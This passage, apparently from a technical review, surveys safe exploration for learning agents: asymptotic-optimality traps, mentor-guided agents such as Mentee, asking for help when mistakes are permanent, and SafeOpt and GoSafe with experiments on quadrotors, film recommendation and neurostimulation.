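Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. Their proof works for any event, so it also covers irreparable damage to people or property that leaves the agent intact. With probability 1, an asymptotically optimal agent will either cause such damage or lose regular access to it.

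### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns an infinite future, so it doesn't predict when, or whether, a particular machine will come to harm during its working life. Asymptotic optimality doesn't constrain any finite stretch of behaviour. A designer could make an agent follow a cautious script for its first billion steps and explore only afterwards, and the agent would still meet the definition. If its owner retired it before it began exploring, it might never press the switch. The theorem shows that a designer cannot combine asymptotic optimality with an assurance that the agent will survive indefinitely with its abilities intact.

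In the comments on a forum post about the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader raised another objection, that the guarantee covers universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know this won't happen, so they can do well without such exhaustive exploration. The researcher who wrote the post replied that people are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

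The objection is reasonable, because the proof depends on the imagined environments with a late jackpot. If a designer can justify excluding them, the theorem doesn't apply. In the dial example, the length scale ruled them out. Safe-set methods all rely on some assumption of this kind, and their safety depends on that assumption being true. But the proof doesn't need the full range of computable environments. It works for any class that contains the true environment and its late-jackpot variants.

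An agent can also escape by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues construct a Bayes-optimal agent, meaning one that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, and show that it eventually stops exploring. It has two actions. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step i and pays 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the possibility that action 1 never pays, and

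1 / ( 2(i + 1)(i + 2) )

to each starting step i. Its discount factor is 0.9. At step 0 there is a one-in-four chance that action 1 already pays. Trying it once and returning to action 0 after a failure is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying, so the agent explores. Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will never pay rises to 102/103. Even if any later payoff began at the very next try, that try would be worth at most

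(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 would already have been enough.

If action 1 does start giving reward at step 200, an agent that has stopped exploring will forever get half the reward it could have. In this example the agent loses only a little reward by exploring, but the same reasoning applies when exploring might destroy it. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent to stop exploring for this reason. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

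A Bayes-optimal agent can be cautious, but only if its designer gives it the right prior. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* argues that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior beliefs, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. An agent that starts out believing traps are rare will explore its way into them.

### Mentee

The same post's author writes, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it," and recommends that a person or another trusted party explore for the agent. Other researchers let the agent explore for itself, but only where it can probably return to known safe states, or place a Bayesian limit on its probability of causing harm.

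Cohen and colleagues turned the idea of a trusted explorer into an agent called Mentee. At each step, Mentee either maximises expected reward under its current beliefs or lets a mentor, who might be a human, choose the action. It never chooses an exploratory action itself. The mentor need not be an expert at the task but must be trustworthy about danger.

Mentee has two sets of beliefs, one about which environment it is in and one about what policy the mentor follows. From these it works out how much it would expect to learn about both if the mentor took over for the next m steps. The probability that it defers is

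β = Σₘ Σₖ 1 / ( m²(m + 1) ) × min( 1, (η/m) × V(m, k) )

where m runs over all lengths of mentoring, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and V(m, k) is the expected information gain from m steps of mentoring that began k steps ago. The constant η sets how readily the agent asks. The fractions add up to 1 over all m and k, so β cannot exceed 1. With η at 0.1, an expected gain of 2 bits from one step of mentoring contributes 0.1 to the probability, while an expected gain of 0.02 bits contributes 0.001. The terms with k above zero give the mentor some chance of finishing a stretch that has already begun.

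This probability tends to zero because there is only a limited amount to learn. Over its whole lifetime, the agent can't expect to gain more information than the entropy of its prior beliefs. If it began with eight equally likely combinations of environment and mentor, for example, the limit would be 3 bits. With infinitely many environments the entropy could be infinite, so Cohen and colleagues use priors with finite entropy.

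Suppose one of the terms in β exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often. Each time, both the expected information from m steps of mentoring and the chance that the mentor took all m steps would be at least some fixed positive amount. Each occasion would therefore add at least a fixed positive amount to the expected total information, making it infinite. Since that total is finite, each term must fall to zero, and so must β.

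Inq explores less and less for the same reason, but it still tries everything. An exploration probability can tend to zero and still produce infinitely many explorations, as it does when the probability at step t is 1/t. The mentor's choice of actions, not the falling exploration rate, therefore protects Mentee while it explores.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's value in the long run is at least as high as its mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee's horizon is bounded, as it is under ordinary discounting, and that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers. Unlike an agent that only imitates, Mentee can also do better than its mentor.

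The experiment tested Mentee on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Some cells at least five moves from the start held dispensers that gave 1 point with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap, which deducted 30 points on every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than BayesExp, Inq, a Thompson sampling agent and the mentor. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 percent of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

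The comparison favours Mentee, the only learning agent with help from a mentor that knew where every trap was. The experiment also provides little evidence about how Mentee behaves when it acts for itself. All the agents began by assuming that each cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Under this prior, entering an unknown cell carried a one-in-four chance of losing 30 points per step forever, so an agent that only maximised expected reward would have a strong reason to stay out. Cohen and colleagues do not report results for a Bayesian agent that never explored, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the prior.

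### What Mentee does not guarantee

Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward. Suppose the mentor always steps around a frayed cable. Mentee learns that the mentor doesn't touch the cable but never sees what would happen if someone did. If its beliefs about the rest of the world lead it to expect a reward for grabbing the cable, it will grab it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the agent's exploration is safe, not the agent as a whole.

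Like asymptotic optimality, the reward guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor from whatever state Mentee is in, so it doesn't rule out damage. The guarantee still holds after Mentee grabs the cable, because Mentee then does as well as the mentor would in the same wrecked state.

If a mentor can recognise dangerous actions as they come up, Cohen and colleagues think it is better to let the mentor veto them and otherwise leave the agent alone. They doubt that this would work in complex environments. An elaborate and dangerous sequence of actions may be so unfamiliar that a mentor would never carry it out, but would also fail to see the danger when an agent begins it.

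They also compare the problem to raising children. Until a child knows enough to judge unfamiliar risks, parents try to make sure that the child's mistakes are survivable and might cause a broken arm but not a broken neck.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Later work has looked for guarantees that cover all of an agent's actions, including those it takes without help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities, which the agent never observes. It can only carry the mentor's advice over from one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues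 assume that this loses little safety:

| p(x, a) − p(x, a′) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here p is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, a and a′ are the actions the mentor would take in situations x and x′, and L is a constant. The paper calls this assumption local generalization.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its probability of catastrophe tends to 1, even though the mentor would avoid catastrophe with certainty. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 30,000 short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict the next. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. In the rest, it guesses wrong about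 half the time. With L equal to 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 120,000, but there are more than 480,000 wrong guesses, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 percent.

The agent can do well if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, meaning that ordinary learning from feedback would succeed on it if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues runs a standard learner that predicts what the mentor would do and occasionally checks its predictions with the mentor. Before acting on a prediction, the agent finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor gave the same answer. If that situation is too far from the current one, it asks for help. The learner keeps the number of wrong actions small, and the distance test limits how dangerous each one can be. As the planned number of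 steps grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help both tend to zero.

This result concerns only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent could do without being useful. Plaut and colleagues ended the paper by asking whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment that it can permanently damage and never restart. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can under similar assumptions.

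Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). Without outside help or prior knowledge, no agent can be sure of choosing the right one. They criticise asymptotic optimality because it counts an agent that ends up in Hell as a success. They instead start the agent and the mentor from the same place, let each act independently, and compare their total rewards, a comparison that Mentee's guarantee lacks. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the gap between their totals grows with every later step.

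With this stricter measure, the agent's total shortfall over T steps and its total number of questions both grow at a rate of roughly

T^( (2n + 1) / (2n + 2) )

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both totals become negligible as a share of T, but the rate depends heavily on n. Over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the expression comes to about 32,000 when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. An agent that needed ten numbers to describe its situation might thus ask for help more than half the time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from existing data could reduce this considerably.

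The agent must also judge perfectly how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about. In practice this requires a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one is a major open problem. The agent would not ask about an unfamiliar situation that looked familiar, much as Mentee wouldn't ask about the cable if it expected to learn nothing from the mentor. The agent must observe its situation completely and know the class of policies that the mentor's belongs to. Its safety is measured only against the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

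They would also like a theory for agents without a mentor. Such an agent might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful about food after surviving serious food poisoning. Their current model does not include this kind of learning.

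## SafeOpt explores only where safety is established

An agent without a mentor needs other evidence about untried actions. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) let the agent measure safety directly and use each measurement to infer how safe similar actions are. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, depends on similar actions being similarly dangerous, an assumption much like the one Plaut and colleagues make. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) write that SafeOpt's method of identifying the safe set is still the most popular.

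SafeOpt searches a finite list of settings for the best one. An unknown function f gives the true value of each setting, and each trial returns that value plus some noise. The agent must never try a setting whose true value is below a safety threshold h. In the original version, f measures both benefit and safety. For instance, a film recommender looks for the film a user will like most but must avoid films the user would dislike. As with the dial in the earlier example, no trial affects the next one, so the agent can't fall into a trap.

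### One round of SafeOpt

The user supplies a safe seed containing at least one setting, a Gaussian process prior for f, the threshold h and a Lipschitz constant L. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast f can change, so the values of f at two settings a distance d apart differ by at most L × d.

At the start of round t, the Gaussian process gives every setting x a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), based on the readings so far. SafeOpt turns these into an interval that should contain the true value:

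μ(x) − √βₜ × σ(x) to μ(x) + √βₜ × σ(x)

The number βₜ controls how wide the intervals are. SafeOpt keeps only the part of each new interval that overlaps all earlier ones. If a setting's interval ran from 0.2 to 1.0 and the new one runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the agent works with 0.2 to 0.8. Lower limits therefore never fall and upper limits never rise, so a setting certified as safe stays certified. This does no harm as long as every interval contains the true value. If one doesn't, a setting may be wrongly certified, and later low readings cannot reverse that.

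Next, the agent extends the safe set. It certifies a setting x′ if some setting x already in the safe set satisfies

lower(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

where lower(x) is the lower limit of the interval at x and d is the distance between the two settings. The test is pessimistic in two ways. It takes the worst plausible value at x, and it supposes that f drops as steeply as possible all the way to x′. Sui and colleagues also describe a version that certifies x′ when its own lower limit is at least h, which is the test the dial example used. In practice, a user can rely on that test alone and do without a Lipschitz constant.

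The agent must then decide which certified setting to try. Some of them are expanders, which might enlarge the safe set. To find these, SafeOpt repeats the certification test with the upper limit in place of the lower one, so x is an expander if

upper(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

for at least one uncertified x′. Others are potential maximizers, which might be the best setting in the safe set. A setting belongs to this group if its upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit in the safe set. From the two groups together, the agent tries the setting with the widest interval and updates the Gaussian process with the result.

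This last step closely resembles how an agent seeking information gain chooses what to try. However, SafeOpt skips even a very uncertain setting if no plausible value there could extend the safe set or beat the best setting known so far.

### Eleven settings with an unsafe gap

An example without noise shows how the safe set grows and where it stops. The settings are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the threshold is 0, the Lipschitz constant is 1, and the seed is setting 0. The true values, which the agent does not know, are as follows.

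| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Only setting 6 is unsafe, and setting 10 is the best. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent derives its intervals from the Lipschitz constant alone, without a Gaussian process.

The agent tries the seed and gets 3. The value can fall by at most 1 per step, so it must be at least 0 at setting 3, and the agent certifies settings 0 to 3. Setting 3 has the widest interval of possible values in the safe set, from 0 to 6, so the agent tries it next and gets 1.5, which is enough to certify setting 4. The whole run takes five readings.

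| Setting tried | Value | Safe set afterwards | Expanders | Potential maximizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 to 5 | 5 | 0, 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 to 5 | none | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 to 5 | none | 0 |

The safe set stops growing at setting 5, because a value of 0.2 there means the value at setting 6 could be as low as −0.8. The agent uses its last reading to check whether setting 1 beats setting 0, and it settles on setting 0. It never tries setting 2, because after the second reading it knows that the value there is at most 2.5, which is too low to beat the 3 at setting 0 or to certify any new setting as safe.

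The agent also never tries setting 10, which is worth 3.5. Settings 7 to 10 are all safe, but the gap at 6 cuts them off from the seed. If the operator had known that setting 10 was safe and included it in the seed, the agent would have found the best setting.

### The reachable safe set

Sui and colleagues define how far any safe agent could get from a given seed. With noisy readings, an agent can learn a value only to within some error ε. If it knew every value in a set S that precisely, it could add each setting x′ for which

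f(x) − ε − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

for some x in S. It could then measure the new settings, apply the rule again, and continue until no further setting qualified. The result is the reachable safe set.

In the example, the reachable safe set consists of settings 0 to 5 when ε is 0. If the agent can learn values only to within 0.3, the set shrinks to settings 0 to 4, because the value of 1 at setting 4, less 0.3, is too small to cover the step to setting 5. The safe set also depends on the Lipschitz constant. A constant of 2 would be correct but overcautious, and the safe set would stop at setting 3. If the constant were wrongly set to 0.5, the agent would certify every setting up to and including the unsafe setting 6 after its first reading.

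SafeOpt searches for the best value in the reachable safe set, not the best value overall. In the example, the best reachable setting is the seed.

No safe algorithm could avoid this loss with the same information. A second machine could have the same values at settings 0 to 5 and then drop by 1 with every step, reaching −4.8 at setting 10. It satisfies the same Lipschitz constant and gives identical readings at settings 0 to 5, so an agent that jumps to setting 10 on the first machine would also jump on the second. An agent that is safe on both must therefore forgo setting 10 on both, and it loses 0.5 on the first machine as a result.

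A safe setting can also be a barrier. If setting 6 had a value of 0.3, every setting would be safe, but the reading of 0.2 at setting 5 still wouldn't certify setting 6. The limit also applies to agents that learn how a system moves and use that knowledge to choose policies. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that such an agent can't expect to discover a disconnected group of safe policies if doing so would require running policies that might be unsafe.

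### The interval width and the main theorem

Suppose every interval contains the true value. Then f(x) is at least lower(x), and f(x′) is at least f(x) − L × d(x, x′). Any setting that passes the certification test therefore has a value of at least h. SafeOpt tries only settings that pass, so every setting it tries is safe.

Everything thus depends on making the intervals wide enough to contain f at every setting and in every round. For this, Sui and colleagues use a formula from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*:

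βₜ = 2B + 300 × γₜ × log³(t/δ)

Here δ is the probability of failure that the user will accept over the whole run, and γₜ is the most information that any t readings could provide about f. B is an upper limit on the square of f's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, which measures how complex f is relative to the kernel. For example, under a squared-exponential kernel with variance 1, a function that falls from 1 to −1 has a squared norm of at least 2.3 if it falls over two length scales, and at least 401 if it falls over a tenth of a length scale.

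With the prior and noise of the dial example and δ at 0.05, the resulting intervals extend more than 300 standard deviations on either side of the mean by the tenth round. Most practical applications instead use a constant multiplier such as 2 or 3, which according to Stenger and colleagues often invalidates the guarantee.

The main theorem assumes that f changes no faster than L allows and that its squared RKHS norm is at most B. The noise must have mean zero given everything observed so far and stay within a known bound. The seed must contain at least one setting, and all its settings must really be safe. The intervals must use the formula for βₜ above.

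Under these assumptions, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every setting the agent ever tries is safe and that its answer becomes nearly optimal. Its answer in any round is the certified setting with the highest lower limit. After t* rounds, the value of that setting is within ε of the best value in the reachable safe set, where t* is the smallest whole number satisfying

t* / (β × γ) ≥ C × (N + 1) / ε²

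Here β and γ take their values at round t*. N is the number of settings the agent could reach with noise-free readings, and C is 8 / log(1 + 1/σ²), where σ² describes the noise.

The formula includes N because the safe set can grow only a limited number of times. Between expansions, the agent keeps measuring the most uncertain expanders and potential maximizers, which narrows their intervals. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next measurement enlarges the safe set or the agent has already certified everything it could reach with error ε. As the potential maximizers' intervals narrow, the agent also identifies a nearly optimal setting.

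The theorem is little help in planning how many trials to run. For the example's six reachable settings, with the dial's prior and noise, an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 0.05, the formula gives a t* of more than a billion. This is a worst-case figure, and the experiments by Sui and colleagues took far fewer rounds.

The agent also can't learn L and B safely as it goes along, because the user has to supply them before the first trial. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that such algorithms can't currently ensure safety in practice if they rely on a numerical bound on the RKHS norm.

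### Synthetic functions, films and spinal stimulation

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, the algorithm that Srinivas and colleagues analysed. GP-UCB tries the setting with the highest upper limit, even if it isn't certified as safe. Among the four dial settings in the earlier table, with intervals of two standard deviations, it would choose setting 1, which is uncertified but has the highest upper limit, about 2.50. Sui and colleagues also tested Safe-UCB, a hybrid that applies the GP-UCB rule only within SafeOpt's safe set.

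In the first experiment, Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a 50-by-50 grid. They started each algorithm from 100 random safe seeds per function and ran it for 100 rounds. Conditions were close to ideal because the algorithms had the correct kernel and the Lipschitz constant was estimated from the slopes of sampled functions. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were very unlikely to try settings with values below the threshold, while GP-UCB tried a number of them.

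On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value than Safe-UCB. Safe-UCB sometimes neglected settings just above the threshold because their values were low, although readings there would have enlarged the safe set. It then got stuck at a local optimum. GP-UCB, which is not restricted to safe settings, exceeded the best reachable value on average, which shows how much the safety constraint reduced performance.

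The second experiment used MovieLens-100k, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 5 that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. Sui and colleagues used the ratings of one group of users to describe each film by 20 numbers, and tested the algorithms on other users. The safety threshold was the average of all ratings. The algorithms could recommend only films that the test user had rated, so each recommendation had a real rating.

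For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB started with *Star Wars*, *Men in Black* and *A Close Shave*, but its fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold. Over 300 rounds and many users, GP-UCB made an unsafe recommendation much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, which still very occasionally made one. When Sui and colleagues let GP-UCB continue after a violation, it covered nearly all of the reachable safe set, but its recommendations had a lower average rating.

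The third experiment used recorded data from rats to test the algorithms on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, which can help restore movement after an injury. The data included the muscle activity triggered by each of 351 stimulations, which used 126 electrode configurations. Each configuration was a point in four dimensions, giving the positions of the two electrode poles. The algorithms had to find configurations that produced strong activity while avoiding those whose response fell below a threshold, since bad configurations can be painful and set back recovery.

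The results resembled those for films. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable safe set. Their average responses were nearly equal and clearly better than GP-UCB's. However, Sui and colleagues had fitted the kernel to experimental recordings, which a clinician would not have for a new patient. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) tested a later variant called StageOpt on a live patient. StageOpt finishes expanding the safe set before it looks for the best setting.

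Across the three experiments, Safe-UCB was about as safe as SafeOpt, although it does not use expanders. The safety therefore comes from the certification test, which both algorithms use. SafeOpt's more elaborate way of choosing trials mainly helps it reach more of the safe region, and this advantage was slight on the film data.

### Crossing the gap with a backup controller

SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event, in which the agent commits to a setting and then sees the result. But a trial on a robot takes time, and a computer can interrupt it. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses such interruptions to look for safe regions that are cut off from the seed. The algorithm runs controllers it has not certified, monitors the robot, and switches to a trusted backup controller before the robot leaves the region where the backup works.

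GoSafe starts by running SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state. When this yields nothing more, it also varies the starting state to learn the states from which each safe controller keeps the robot safe. This produces a map of states, each with at least one backup controller. GoSafe tries uncertified controllers only after building this map, and always from a state on it.

If the robot reaches the edge of the map during such a trial, GoSafe activates the backup. If the trial finishes uninterrupted, the new controller counts as safe, and SafeOpt can explore around it. An interrupted controller may still be safe, so GoSafe reconsiders it when the map has grown.

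Suppose each of the eleven settings in the example were a controller for a robot with a suitable backup. GoSafe could run controller 10, find that the robot stayed on the map, and then certify controllers 7 to 9. On the second machine, where controller 10 is dangerous, GoSafe would interrupt the trial. The argument about the two machines does not apply here because the agent can tell them apart during a trial, before any harm occurs.

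GoSafe requires more assumptions than SafeOpt. The robot's current state and its controller must fully determine what happens next, or a backup that once worked from a given state might fail there later. The agent needs a Lipschitz constant for changes in the starting state as well as for changes in the controller. The theory also assumes continuous monitoring, but real sensors take readings at intervals, so the agent must intervene early enough to allow for the robot's movement between readings.

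Safety must also depend on the state at each moment, such as the robot's distance from a wall. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) explain in *GoSafeOpt* that a limit on total cost would not work, because the cost before the switch to the backup and the cost after it could each be acceptable while their sum is too high. A backup also can't help when a single action causes harm at once, as when a doctor injects a drug that can't be withdrawn.

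Even when all the assumptions hold, GoSafe may miss the best controller. Baumann and colleagues' guarantee that it finds a nearly optimal one applies only if the best controller never takes the robot to the edge of the largest map GoSafe could build. If the best controller briefly takes the robot outside that map and back, GoSafe interrupts it every time.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a motorised arm that rotates horizontally to balance a pole upright on its end. They tuned two numbers in the controller, using a fixed interval width of three standard deviations. The SafeOpt stage took 20 trials and the mapping stage another 100. GoSafe then had to interrupt most of the uncertified trials, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. On the same pendulum, a method that discourages failures but allows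 them found a similar controller in less than a quarter as many trials: 28 in one run, with 10 failures, and 18 in another, with 7 failures.

Mapping quickly becomes impractical as machines get more complex, and Sukhija and colleagues report that GoSafe works poorly when describing the state takes more than three numbers. Their successor to GoSafe, GoSafeOpt, builds the map without extra trials. If a controller is safe over a whole trial, it is also safe from every state the robot passes through, so GoSafeOpt records that controller as a backup for all of those states.

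Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a simulated robot arm with a six-dimensional state, in 20 runs of 200 trials. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controller, while GoSafeOpt reached a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best score from an exhaustive search. About 99.9 percent of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100 percent for SafeOpt. The failures occurred while GoSafeOpt was exploring as SafeOpt does, not while it was trying uncertified controllers with a backup. On a real arm, GoSafeOpt had no failures in three runs of 50 trials and again found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt did. However, Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task had separate safe regions.

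An agent can also use measurements from a related task to identify safe settings on the far side of a gap. In *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024), agents that did this explored several separate regions that an agent with data from only one task could not reach. Safety then depends partly on the assumption that the two tasks are alike.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) takes a riskier approach that can judge a setting by the upper limit of its interval instead of the lower one. Its guarantee covers each trial separately, not the whole run. When the upper limit is above the model's mean, the guaranteed probability that each trial is safe is less than one half.

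## SafeOpt on robots and in medicine

The first real robot that SafeOpt tuned was a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) let the algorithm choose new controller settings from one flight to the next, though a bad choice could have crashed the aircraft. According to Stenger and colleagues, this work introduced safe Bayesian optimization to robotics. Bayesian optimization methods, including SafeOpt and GP-UCB, use a probabilistic model to search for the best setting. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development*, Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) distinguish constrained Bayesian optimization, in which only the final answer has to respect the limits, from safe Bayesian optimization, in which every trial must do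 so with high probability.

### Thirty flights

On each flight the quadrotor had to move one metre to a new position, and the researchers scored five seconds of flight. SafeOpt tuned two numbers, called gains, that set how strongly the controller reacts to position errors and how strongly it damps the motion.

Berkenkamp and colleagues supplied the safe seed, a pair of gains that kept the aircraft stable but made it fly poorly. A trial counted as unsafe if its score was much worse than the seed's. They needed this margin because the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring gains as safe if the threshold had been the seed's own score.

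The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, including some that were certain to cause a crash. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with an unstable pair in one corner of the range, where the model was most uncertain. SafeOpt instead made its first three trials close together, near the seed. It then took wider steps to enlarge the safe set, and finally tested closely spaced gains around the best ones. None of the 30 flights in the run scored below the threshold. The tuned controller moved the aircraft quickly and smoothly to its new position. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight paths and give no percentage.

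Thirty flights without a failure are weak evidence about rare failures. If each flight had a 1 percent chance of crashing, 30 flights would still finish without a crash about 74 percent of the time.

The researchers also set up the model cautiously. They assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1, within a range 0.7 wide, could greatly affect performance, and they kept this assumption fixed instead of fitting it to the data during the flights. A length scale shorter than necessary requires extra flights but doesn't make the certificates less reliable.

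### A crash and a second safety limit

The score on those flights penalised violent control, so a low score was a fair sign of danger. In other tasks, good performance and safety conflict. A robot's shortest path, for example, may run close to an obstacle. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, therefore extended SafeOpt to handle safety measures that are separate from performance. The problem becomes

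maximise f(a) subject to gᵢ(a) ≥ 0 for every i

where a is the setting, f is the performance and each gᵢ is a safety measure. Every trial measures all of these functions. The algorithm certifies a setting only if the lower limit of every gᵢ is at least zero.

The researchers tried this on a different quadrotor controller, again with two parameters. A time constant sets how quickly the controller tries to correct an error, and a damping ratio limits how much it overshoots. Performance now depended only on how closely the quadrotor followed its target position. With a limit on performance alone, the algorithm started from a seed time constant of 0.9 and eventually classified values as low as 0.3 as safe. The quadrotor then crashed badly, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

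Short time constants make the controller amplify measurement noise, which can cause a crash and an abrupt drop in performance. The Gaussian process model was based on the assumption that the function had no such drops, so its certificates did not guarantee safety near the edge.

Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a limit on rotation, because a quadrotor that oscillates around its target is probably close to trouble. The new safety measure was

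g₂(a) = 0.5 − highest angular velocity during the flight

in radians per second. With this addition, the algorithm stopped expanding before it violated either limit. It improved performance by raising the damping ratio, which allowed slightly shorter time constants. The margin was thin. The manoeuvre is hard to fly with less than 0.4 radians per second of rotation, which leaves at most about 0.1 before the limit, and the researchers had assumed measurement noise of the same size.

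In another test, the aircraft flew a circle with a radius of one metre at one metre per second. A setting now counted as unsafe if the root-mean-square deviation from the planned path exceeded 0.2 metres, or if rotation exceeded the same limit as before. SafeOpt again tried only safe settings. The researchers then used the data from these flights to begin a search at higher speeds. They made speed an extra input to the model and chose the highest speed at which it could certify at least one setting as safe. They safely reached 1.8 metres per second, beyond which the aircraft strayed too far from the circle.

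The algorithm used the same kind of certification test in the run that crashed as in the runs that didn't, but the researchers chose different things to measure.

### Brain stimulation with weak effects

Neuromodulation treats disorders of the nervous system by stimulating it, often with electricity. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a clinician then adjusts the stimulation for each patient by trial and error. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) point out in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* that slightly too much current in the wrong place can cause a seizure. Sensitivity also varies from patient to patient.

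Dastin-van Rijn and Widge simulated the tuning of two parameters, the amplitude of the stimulation and the width of its pulses. They expressed the strength of an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual readings. Most of the published effects they reviewed had a d below 0.5. In one experiment, stimulation shortened reaction times with a d of only 0.185. To distinguish an effect of that size from zero by two standard errors takes about

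(2 / 0.185)² ≈ 117 readings

at a single setting. The quadrotor needed only 30 flights for its whole search.

Each simulated search began in the low corner of the range and ran for 1,200 trials. When the effect size d was below 0.3, standard methods did not consistently find the best setting. At the weakest effect, two of the five selection rules did no better than choosing at random.

The main cause was oversampling at the edges of the permitted range. A setting at the edge can have tested neighbours on only one side, so the Gaussian process stays more uncertain there and the algorithm keeps going back. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge corrected this by rescaling the inputs and using a kernel that discourages sampling at the boundary. With both changes, the search worked reliably down to a d of 0.1.

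The simulations gave the optimizer the true safety limit in advance, so they test whether it finds a good setting but not whether it can learn the limit safely. The result is still relevant to SafeOpt, which by design takes many readings near the edge of its safe set. If side effects are as hard to measure as these benefits, SafeOpt would need many readings near the limit before it could certify the next step as safe.

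Weak effects are easier to handle with a single parameter. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* used ordinary Bayesian optimization to tune the stimulation amplitude for six rats. In every rat, the search settled on an amplitude that shortened reaction times and was close to the one systematic testing had found.

### Safe sets in animals and patients

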